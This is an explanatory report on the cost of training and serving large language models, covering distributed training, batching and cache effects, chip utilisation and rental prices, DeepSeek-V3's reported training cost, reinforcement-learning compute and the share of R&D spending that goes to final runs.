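Suppose the developer splits the worked model's 4,300 chips between two cities. At every update, each site must send the other 200 gigabytes of gradients. A dedicated line carrying 100 gigabits per second would take 16 seconds to send them, while the computation takes 1.4 seconds, so the run would take more than ten times as long. To keep up with the computation, the line would have to carry about 1.2 terabits per second. The largest companies can build such links. Google's first *Gemini* report (2023) describes training its largest model across several data centres over the company's own network, with all the chips updating in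 step.

A developer without such a network can exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site makes hundreds of updates on its own and then shares only the overall change in its weights. In tests on small language models with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If the two cities exchanged weights every 500 updates, communication would take 16 seconds for every 11 or 12 minutes of computation, a loss of about 2%.

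In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The chips spent 83% to 96% of their time computing, and utilisation was 36% to 41%, about as good as in a single data centre. But the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, 1/150 of the worked model's compute. It is also two years old, so it is weak evidence of the current limit. Utilisation also doesn't measure how much the model learns from each token, which may fall because copies diverge more the longer they train separately.

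Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because much of the work is generating attempts. The machines that do this need a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, but they don't have to exchange gradients after every batch.

### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

A chip must fetch a weight from memory before it can multiply by it. The model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, so if the prompt has 1,500 tokens, the chip uses each weight it fetches in 1,500 multiplications. When the model generates a reply to a single user, it produces one token at a time, and the chip must fetch every weight in the model again for each token.

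Erdil's simplest formula compares the two tasks. If the system writes *b* replies at once, each round of one token per reply takes

$$t = \max\left(\frac{sP}{M}, \; \frac{2Pb}{F}\right)$$

where *s* is the number of bytes per parameter, *M* the speed of the memory in bytes per second and *F* the speed of arithmetic in FLOP per second. The first term is the time to fetch the weights and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the slower one sets the pace.

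Each second, an H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes from memory and perform 10¹⁵ operations. Eight of them would take 7.6 milliseconds to fetch the worked model's 200 gigabytes of weights, but only 0.025 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. With only one user to serve, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time. Batching solves this by writing replies to many users at once, using each fetched weight for all of them. The costs below assume $2 per chip-hour.

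| Replies written at once | Time per round | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.6 ms | 0.3% | $33.67 |
| 10 | 7.6 ms | 3% | $3.37 |
| 100 | 7.6 ms | 33% | $0.34 |
| 303 | 7.6 ms | 100% | $0.11 |

Adding users to a batch costs nothing extra until it reaches 303 replies. Beyond that, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token. A model with few users can't fill its batches, so its tokens cost more.

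Real systems fall well short of the last row, partly because the chips have to read the key–value cache from memory for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching doesn't spread the cost of reading it. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, whose cache takes about 360 kilobytes per token of text. For 100,000 tokens of text, one user's cache takes 36 gigabytes, and reading it costs at least $6.06 per million tokens written.

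If the worked model had the same size of cache, eight H100s would have room for only 12 conversations of that length alongside the weights. Each round would take 24 milliseconds, and a million tokens would cost about $8.90, 80 times the best case in the table. Newer designs use a much smaller cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2, but has to do more arithmetic.

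The cache can also save money between requests. When a user adds a message to a long conversation, the system can reload the stored results for everything before it. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, DeepSeek's service received 608 billion input tokens on one day in early 2025, and 56% of them were already in its cache. The company charged $0.14 per million for cached tokens and $0.55 for the rest. AI agents that write software repeat even more of their input. In recordings of such work described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the median request had 140,000 tokens, and an ideal cache could have supplied a median of 99.2% of the input.

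The other constraint on batching is the speed each user needs. In one setup that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Customers who buy a fast mode are therefore paying for a mostly idle chip. Speculative decoding recovers some of the lost output. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it reads a prompt, instead of generating them one at a time. Erdil estimates that this can double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

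### The dollar formula

Rented chips have a price per hour, so the bill for any number of operations is

$$\text{dollars} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3{,}600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

with the peak speed in FLOP per second and 3,600 seconds to the hour. For the worked model's training run, with a peak of 10¹⁵, utilisation of 40% and a price of $2,

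$$\frac{9 \times 10^{24}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3{,}600} = 6.25 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

which costs $12.5 million. The same 9 × 10²⁴ operations spent on serving at 10% utilisation take 25 million chip-hours and cost $50 million.

Training costs $0.83 per million tokens, writing costs $1.11, and reading costs $0.28 if it reaches the same 40% utilisation as training. An exchange with a 1,500-token prompt and a 500-token reply costs about a tenth of a cent, more than half of it for the reply. Serving takes as many operations as training did after 45 trillion tokens. It costs as much as training did after about 26 trillion tokens with this mix of reading and writing, or after 11 trillion if the model only writes.

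### Is 40% a fair figure for training?

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1, a dense model, used 38% to 43% of its H100s' peak computing throughput. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses that figure for its own cost estimates. Small clusters can do better. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports about 50% for its mid-sized models on four H100s.

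Several recent runs on larger clusters had far lower percentages. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for steady training on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, 18% after counting restarts, and 13.7% in a later stage of training. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters active, so its chips do little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports 21% in pretraining on up to 512 GPUs, about 8% in the next stage, and less than 10% in post-training.

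xAI's figure was lower still. Its utilisation was around 11%, according to an internal memo described in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The company had about 500,000 GPUs, and a figure for a whole fleet may include chips waiting between experiments, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for one run. A researcher at a rival company called 11% appallingly low but said that most competitors found it hard to pass 40%.

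Some of this waste is avoidable. *InfraRSI* (2026) tuned the software for four training workloads, on chips of the same generation as the H100, and raised average utilisation from 17.4% to 30.0%. The same improvement would cut the cost of training the worked model from $29 million to $17 million. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining in their estimates of what Chinese developers spent. That range looks more realistic for a typical run than 40%. At 20%, the worked model costs $25 million to train.

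### Is 10% a fair figure for serving?

Erdil estimates that chips reach at least 50% utilisation when reading prompts, and about 17% when writing output with Llama 3 70B. The 17% figure seems to be a share of the speed the chip can sustain, which Erdil takes to be 70% of the advertised peak. Erdil's cost of $0.70 per million tokens implies about 11% of the advertised peak.

We can check this against measured speeds. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes serving DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s, with separate machines for reading prompts and writing replies so that new prompts don't interrupt replies in progress. It also quotes DeepSeek's production figures. The last two rows below come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, which cover a model of the same size and count prompt and reply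 tokens together. Utilisation is each speed multiplied by 2 operations for each of the 37 billion active parameters, divided by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| System and task | Tokens per second per chip | Utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGLang Team, reading | 6,540 | 48% |
| SGLang Team, writing | 2,790 | 21% |
| DeepSeek, reading (uncached) | 4,030 | 30% |
| DeepSeek, writing | 1,850 | 14% |
| SemiAnalysis, H100 at 50 tokens per second per user | 74 | 0.5% |
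| SemiAnalysis, H200 at 50 tokens per second per user | 982 | 7% |

These chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the percentages halve for work done in 8 bits. DeepSeek's day of traffic gives a similar result. The service processed 434 billion tokens that were not in the cache, which cost $87,072 at $2 per chip-hour. For reading and writing combined, that is about 20% of the 16-bit peak, or 10% of the 8-bit peak. So 10% is a reasonable assumption for a busy service, though a little pessimistic for one that reads much more than it writes.

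SGLang Team's high figures depend on serving each user slowly, at about ten tokens per second. At 50 tokens per second, the H100's utilisation fell to half a percent. The H200 handled 13 times as many tokens as the H100. It has the same arithmetic speed but more and faster memory, so hardly any of the difference can come from arithmetic.

### Chip prices

Until early 2026, $2 an hour was a fair price for renting an H100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that by then companies had rented all the capacity available without a contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of actual transactions at $2.74 in October 2026 and the median advertised price at $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls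 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $2.95 by 28 November. At that price, training the worked model costs $18 million at 40% utilisation, and using the same number of operations to serve it costs $74 million at 10%.

The November report also lists an H200 at $6.88, more than twice the price of an H100 with the same arithmetic speed, so renters are evidently paying for memory.

Prices for the newest chips are much less certain. EconoTimes puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour but doesn't explain how it derives this "implied" price. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* uses $2.26 to $3.00 an hour. The lower figures may reflect long contracts or the cost of owning a chip, and the higher one may reflect the price of renting a chip at short notice.

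The advertised peak speed of a chip can be twice the peak that applies to ordinary training. Nvidia advertises 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That figure applies only when half of the numbers being multiplied are zeros in a fixed pattern, which ordinary training doesn't use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) therefore halves it to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Putting the advertised number into the formula with an ordinary utilisation figure gives half the true cost.

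### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time for 9 × 10²⁴ operations on H100s, holding the others at $2 an hour, 40% for training and 10% for serving. The ranges come from the measurements above, though the 18% is Beam's figure for a newer chip.

| Input | Range | Resulting bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price, for training | $1.70 to $3.53 an hour | $11 million to $22 million |
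| Utilisation in training | 43% to 18% | $12 million to $28 million |
| Price, for serving | $1.70 to $3.53 an hour | $43 million to $88 million |
| Utilisation in serving | 20% to 0.5% | $25 million to $1 billion |

Serving utilisation matters most by a wide margin, and it depends largely on how fast the product must reply, how long its conversations are and how many people use the model at once. The 0.5% figure is an extreme case, because eight H100s don't have enough memory to hold that model in 8-bit form. Still, SemiAnalysis measured a thirtyfold drop in output from slow to fast replies on a single setup, so old chips alone don't explain the range.

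Price and utilisation matter about equally to the cost of training on an H100, but price matters much more on a B300. With a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and Beam's 18% utilisation, a B300 does almost exactly as much useful arithmetic per hour as an H100 at 40%, so the worked model would again need about 6.2 million chip-hours. That costs $14 million to $19 million at SemiAnalysis' prices and $67 million at EconoTimes' price. A dense model would probably achieve higher utilisation than Beam, which would lower all three figures but not close the gap between them.

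## Adding up the cost of developing a model

The $12.5 million calculated for the worked model covers one successful pretraining run. Before the run, the developer has to find out which design, data and settings to use, which can cost several times as much as the run itself. Afterwards, the developer still has to turn the pretrained model into a product. A quoted "training cost" often covers only the pretraining run.

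### What belongs on the bill

The developer first runs small-scale experiments, training small models to compare ideas and then larger ones to check that the best ideas still work as the model grows. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some innovations take many operations to develop, while others take few but need a lot of hardware at once. For example, testing a new way of dividing a model among 4,000 chips might take only an hour, but the developer needs all 4,000 chips for that hour.

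The next cost is generated data, which is text that existing models write to train new ones. If the model in the worked example wrote a trillion tokens, it would use 2 × 10²³ operations, about 2% of its own training compute. At $1.11 per million tokens, that would cost $1.1 million, or 9% of the price of the training run. The share of the price is higher than the share of compute because generation uses chips less efficiently than training does. A developer that kept only one token in ten would pay $11 million for a trillion usable tokens.

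Generated data is getting cheaper. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, reports that the cost of running one set of capability tests has been falling about 73-fold a year. It infers that good examples of reasoning for post-training now cost far less to produce. Developers may respond by generating more of them, so total spending may not fall.

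A broken chip can force a training run to restart from the last saved copy of the weights. Sometimes the loss jumps and doesn't recover, so the developer has to go back to an earlier copy or abandon the run. Reflection AI's Beam run lost about a seventh of its chip time to restarts.

The final training run, which consists of pretraining and post-training, then produces the model that the company releases. The company may also train models that it never releases, because they perform worse than it hoped or because it wants them only for internal work.

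Staff are the largest cost outside compute for which there are public figures. According to Epoch AI's compilation of company accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, or 34 cents for each dollar of R&D compute, and Z.ai spent $72 million in the first half of the year, or 39 cents. These figures cover all employees and include pay in shares. For Anthropic in 2025, staff and all other costs outside compute came to about $2.9 billion, or 71 cents for each dollar of R&D compute.

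### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost of recent years comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the GPU-hours DeepSeek used by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
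| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are believable. With 37 billion active parameters, the 6*PD* rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining. Dividing by the chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, about 35% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and utilisation was about 17% of that peak. Neither figure is suspiciously high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimated 2.5 million chip-hours using its own formulas. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

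So the $5.6 million is a fair price for what it covers. Directly after giving the total, DeepSeek openly states that it excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments", which change or remove one part of a system to see what difference it makes. The total also excludes salaries. There were no failed runs to leave out, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the weights.

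The excluded work was probably substantial. DeepSeek had already tested V3's attention and mixture-of-experts designs in its previous model, V2, and had to develop a way of training in 8-bit numbers that nobody had shown to work at this scale. It also had to pay to make the R1-series model whose reasoning V3 learned to imitate during post-training. Learning from that model helps explain how post-training could take only 0.2% of the chip-hours.

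Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the cost of creating a model like V3 from scratch. Others compared it with figures that may cover different costs. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares it with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Over 21 months, that would cut GPT-4's cost by a factor of nearly seven, to between $7 million and $15 million. Most of the apparent gap is therefore expected from the passage of time.

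Comparing one run with a whole company's budget is worse. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. That is a thousand times DeepSeek's figure, but it covers experiments and serving customers as well as training runs.

### Training made largely of inference

Post-training accounted for a negligible share of DeepSeek-V3's training cost. Reinforcement learning can make post-training much more expensive, because the model has to generate the text it learns from.

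*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. Some chips, the generators, run the model to produce 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. Software checks the answers and scores each attempt. Other chips, the trainers, then update the weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each right attempt a value of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, though the developer has still paid for the attempts.

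For an attempt of *T* tokens by a model with *P* parameters, the operations are

$$\underbrace{2PT}_{\text{writing the attempt}} + \underbrace{6PT}_{\text{learning from it}} = 8PT$$

The worked model uses 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write an attempt of 10,000 tokens and 6 × 10¹⁵ to learn from it. Generation is a quarter of the arithmetic, but it usually takes more than half of the time because the model writes one token at a time. The table assumes a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation in the learning step.

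| Utilisation in generation | Time to write | Time to learn | Generation's share of time | Overall utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 57% | 23% |
| 5% | 40 seconds | 15 seconds | 73% | 15% |
| 1% | 200 seconds | 15 seconds | 93% | 4% |

These are seconds of one chip's time. In practice many chips share the work and write many attempts at once.

Generation takes an even larger share of the total when the developer discards some attempts. If the developer trains on only half of them, each useful attempt requires generating two, and the first row becomes 40 seconds of generation for 15 of learning. Grading can also add inference. Comparing a number with the right answer takes almost no computation, but judging an essay or a long proof may require running another large model.

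Developers can use larger batches when generating text for training than when serving users, because no one is waiting for a reply. But attempts vary greatly in length, and a system that waits for the slowest one leaves chips idle. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of organising the work. In one, the generators run continuously. They receive new weights whenever the trainers finish an update, even in the middle of an attempt, and continue the attempt with the updated model. Both methods led to about the same final performance, but the continuous one needed less compute to reach it.

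Reinforcement learning also provides little feedback for the compute it uses. In the standard setup of this study, one update uses 48 problems with 16 attempts each, and an attempt can contain up to 14,336 tokens of reasoning and answer. With the worked model, an update could take up to 11 million tokens and 8.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly four times the operations in a pretraining update. It would produce 768 scores to learn from, one for each attempt, while a pretraining update has a correct answer to learn from at each of 4 million positions.

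### How far does more reinforcement learning help?

The largest published study of this question is the one by Khatri and colleagues. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200s, mostly to train a dense model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted a curve to it:

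$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ the starting pass rate and *R*_C the pass rate after using *C*. *A* is the ceiling that the method approaches, *C*_mid the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *B* is 1, three times *C*_mid achieves three-quarters of the possible gain and nine times *C*_mid achieves nine-tenths, so late in a run a lot of extra compute brings only a small improvement.

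The researchers combined the best choices from their experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL. To test whether the curve could predict a long run, they fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours and extrapolated to 100,000. The actual results followed the prediction closely. Such predictions help with budgeting because a developer can stop an unpromising run early instead of paying for all of it.

Short experiments can still mislead, because some methods did better than others at first but had a lower ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while many other changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the 0.09 increase is unlikely to be chance.

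The evidence is strongest for problems of the same kind as those used in training. Khatri and colleagues found similarly predictable curves when they trained on both mathematics and programming, and when they used a larger mixture-of-experts model. The larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. These results don't show how well the curve would predict progress on work that is hard to grade.

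The study's own budget is a small example of how experiments use most of the computing in development. Its longest run took at most a quarter of the total chip-hours. Individual experiments took up to 16,000 chip-hours each, and the researchers needed many of them to decide how to set up the longest run.

### How large this stage has become

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model built on V3, used about 100,000 H800 hours for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for this stage at 3.75% of that used for pretraining, which matches the ratio of chip-hours. The ratio of operations was probably lower, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when generating text than during pretraining.

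*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, or 258,048 chip-hours, and cost $0.53 million. The developer had also pretrained the model on an additional 7.5 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency, that pretraining would take about 1.7 million chip-hours for a model with 46 billion active parameters, so reinforcement learning used roughly 15% as many chip-hours. The percentage would be lower if the original pretraining were included.

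Both models date from 2025, when the compute used for reinforcement learning was already rising quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that it increased more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, with a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Reinforcement learning's share of OpenAI's training compute is uncertain even for the older models. Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's o-series reasoning models used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they started from.

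Suppose the developer of the worked model uses a tenth as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, or 9 × 10²³. That is enough for about 112 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If generation runs at 10% utilisation, reinforcement learning takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million, or 17.5% of the cost of pretraining. At 1% utilisation, it costs $13.4 million, which is more than pretraining. We can therefore learn little about cost from a published share of compute unless we know whether it counts operations or chip-hours.

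### The final run's share of research spending

Companies rarely publish what each activity costs, so the best evidence on the full cost of developing a model comes from comparing total R&D compute spending with estimates of what the final training runs cost. Denain and Wu made this comparison for three companies in March 2026. The dollar amounts below for final runs are each company's total spending multiplied by the percentage that went to final runs.

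| Company | Spending period | Release period of models | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | January–December 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

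The release periods start three months after the spending periods because a company pays for a model's training before releasing it. GPT-4.5, for example, probably trained from May to September 2024 but came out in February 2025. The three-month lag is a rough estimate, and a different lag could noticeably change the result where spending is growing fast.

The total spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published before selling shares. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final runs. They took the number of operations used to train each released model, in many cases from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars with the formula used for the worked model. They counted a base model's training only once when the company also released a fine-tuned version.

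Price and utilisation were uncertain, so the estimate came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to see how much the answer varies. Each of the 50,000 repetitions used one price and one level of utilisation for all the models. Prices mostly fell between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour. Using the same values for every model is sensible, because if chips were expensive that year, they were expensive for every model. It also means errors in these inputs don't cancel out between models.

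#### How uncertain the percentages are

Much of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. The top of that range is 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's final-run share to 12.2%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the remaining models, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them.

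MiniMax's total spending also looks too small. The $141 million is meant to cover twelve months, but Epoch AI's compilation of the company's accounts gives $142 million for the last nine. If the first three months added $30 million, the final-run share would fall below 19%. Z.ai's total is also incomplete, because it includes payments to outside computing providers but not the cost of the company's own hardware, so the true share is probably lower than 12.3%.

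OpenAI's figures come from weaker sources. Epoch AI took them from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The reports gave $1 billion for research, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total, including training, at $5 billion. If the cost were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. If it weren't spread, the share would be 12%.

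Most of OpenAI's final-run spending went on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI knew more about the data centre than about the model, so it estimated the cost of the run from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. The high end of all three gives $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Denain and Wu's article gives two different ranges for overall utilisation in reinforcement learning: 5% to 20% in the main text, and 1% to 10% in the appendix that describes the simulation. The calculation more likely used the appendix's range, because the appendix also specifies the probability distribution, but the article doesn't make this clear. If the learning step runs at 40%, generation runs at about 1.4% to 8% under the main text's range and 0.25% to 3% under the appendix's.

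The choice of range affects the cost but not the main finding. For a model that uses a tenth as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, using the middle of the lower range instead of the middle of the higher one raises the cost of the final run by about 40%. Even if the published shares used the higher range and every model were like this one, the same change would raise MiniMax's share only to about 32% and Z.ai's to 17%.

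The final run's share of operations is probably larger than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle while researchers fix errors or decide what to try next. If the rest of R&D runs at half the utilisation of final runs, a 10% share of spending corresponds to an 18% share of operations.

#### What three companies can establish

Three companies are enough to show that OpenAI in 2024 was not unique, since they differ greatly in size and circumstances and no plausible correction makes final runs the majority of spending. But they are too few to explain why the share spent on final runs differs between them. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders. Only MiniMax fits that pattern, and its high share depends heavily on the estimate for one video model.

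The share may also have changed since then. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably took more compute to develop, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Looking only at final runs would have suggested that OpenAI was cutting back.

Anthropic's stock-market filing provides a newer total, but not a fourth figure for the share spent on final training runs. Subtracting Downing's estimate of what the company spent on serving customers from its compute bill for the first half of 2026 leaves about $6 billion, mostly for R&D. Calculating the final runs' share of that would also require knowing how much compute went into each Claude model.

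### The worked model's development bill

If the final run takes 10% of R&D compute spending, the worked model's $12.5 million run means total R&D compute spending would be $125 million. The total would be $130 million using OpenAI's share, $102 million using Z.ai's and $55 million using MiniMax's. If staff cost as much relative to compute as they do at Z.ai and MiniMax, they would cost another $42–49 million, raising the $125 million total to about $170 million.

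These totals grow with the cost of the run. Including the $2.2 million of reinforcement learning raises the cost of the final run to $14.7 million and that of R&D compute to $147 million. If pretraining runs at 20% utilisation instead of 40%, it alone costs $25 million, and the same 10% share puts R&D compute at $250 million.

Multiplying by ten is reasonable for a company's whole research programme but not for every model it trains. The 10% is the cost of one year's final runs as a share of all R&D spending in roughly the same year, including experiments for later models and for ideas that fail. If the developer trained a second model of the same size with the same recipe, it would pay about $12.5 million more for pretraining, not another $125 million. A new company with no recipe would have to pay for much of the research itself or learn from companies that have already done it.

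## Forecasting the cost of running a model

A developer can estimate the cost of a training run before it starts, because it chooses the size of the model and the number of training tokens. But the cost of running the model depends on how many people will use it, what they will ask it to do and how soon a better model will replace it. Reasonable guesses about these can differ several hundredfold. Published figures for inference's share of AI compute range from 5% to 90%, mostly because they are shares of different totals.

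### The lifetime formula

Adding the two cost rules gives a model's lifetime compute. For *P* parameters, *D* training tokens and *T* tokens served,

$$C_{\text{lifetime}} \approx 6PD + 2PT = 2P\,(3D + T)$$

The second form shows that training takes as many operations as serving 3*D* tokens, which gives the break-even of 45 trillion tokens for the worked model. Serving's share of the lifetime total is

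$$\frac{T}{3D + T}$$

The number of parameters cancels out, so for a large model and a small one trained on the same text, serving operations equal training operations after the same number of tokens. Serving reaches 80% of lifetime operations at 12*D* tokens and 90% at 27*D*. For the worked model, that is 180 trillion and 405 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, serving would reach 80% in six months and 90% in a little over thirteen.

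In dollars, the break-even also depends on utilisation and chip prices. It rises if the developer wants serving to match all its R&D compute, because the final run may be only a tenth of that. With *u* for utilisation, *p* for the price of a chip-hour and *f* for the final run's share of R&D compute spending,

$$T_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{3D}{f} \times \frac{u_{\text{serving}}}{u_{\text{training}}} \times \frac{p_{\text{training}}}{p_{\text{serving}}}$$

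Setting *f* to 1 counts only the final run. The table uses the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour, 40% utilisation for training and reading, and 10% for writing. "Mixed use" means three tokens read for each one written.

| What serving has to match | Counted in operations | Counted in dollars, mixed use | Counted in dollars, writing only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pretraining run | 45 trillion | 26 trillion | 11 trillion |
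| All R&D compute, if the run is a tenth of it | 450 trillion | 257 trillion | 113 trillion |

The break-even total of 450 trillion tokens assumes that experiments use chips as efficiently as the final run. If experiments reach only half the final run's utilisation, the same spending buys fewer operations and the total falls to about 250 trillion. The dollar figures don't change, since idle chips cost as much as busy ones. All the models from a research programme can contribute to the total, so no single model has to serve all the tokens.

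*Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to work out the full cost of one request. It adds the cost of running the model on that request, a share of the cost of making the hardware, and the cost of experiments and training divided by the number of requests over the model's life. A rental price already includes the hardware. For the model in the worked example, an exchange of 2,000 tokens costs about 0.1 cents to serve. Spreading $125 million of R&D compute over 10 billion exchanges adds 1.25 cents to each, while spreading it over a trillion adds about 0.01 cents.

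Fernandez and colleagues apply the method to carbon emissions and warn that operation counts often correlate poorly with energy use or speed. They also want every comparison to specify what the system delivers, such as a batch of answered requests. This matters for cost forecasts because the number of tokens needed to finish a piece of work can vary greatly.

### What a forecast has to guess

The number of tokens served is a product of several guesses:

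$$T = \text{users} \times \text{tasks per user per day} \times \text{calls per task} \times \text{tokens per call} \times \text{days in service}$$

A call is one request to the model. In ordinary chat, each task takes one call, and the user sees all the tokens the model writes. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, which the product may hide, so the developer may pay for tokens the user never sees. If the model in the worked example receives a 1,500-token prompt and writes a 500-token reply, adding 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning doubles the total number of tokens. It more than triples the cost, because each token the model writes costs more than each token it reads.

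Agents multiply the number of calls to a model. A coding agent reads some files, makes a change, runs a test, reads the result and tries again, sending the model the whole history so far at each step. Spending can therefore grow without a matching increase in users, as Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* points out. Ferreira's *The enduring paradox of the AI economy* (2026) describes how costs can spiral even as models become more efficient, and calls "token amplification" the word of the day.

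Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, each with a 140,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply. The prompt length is the median in the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded. If the system processed every prompt from the beginning, the task would take 7 million tokens. With an ideal cache holding 99.2% of the input, only about 1,100 tokens of each prompt are new, and the total falls to 80,000.

Those 80,000 tokens cost more than the same number in short exchanges. The worked model has to compare each one with up to 140,000 earlier tokens, which takes 2.3 times as much arithmetic as applying its parameters. The long history also fills the chips' memory. Even with a compact cache of about 70 kilobytes per token, like DeepSeek-V3's, eight H100s have room for only 44 such conversations, and generating text costs at least $2.40 per million tokens instead of $1.11.

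| Task on the worked model | Tokens processed | Serving cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short exchange | 2,000 | 0.1 cents |
| Short exchange with hidden reasoning | 4,000 | 0.3 cents |
| Agent task, ideal cache | 80,000 | 11 cents |
| Agent task, no cache | 7 million | about $4 |

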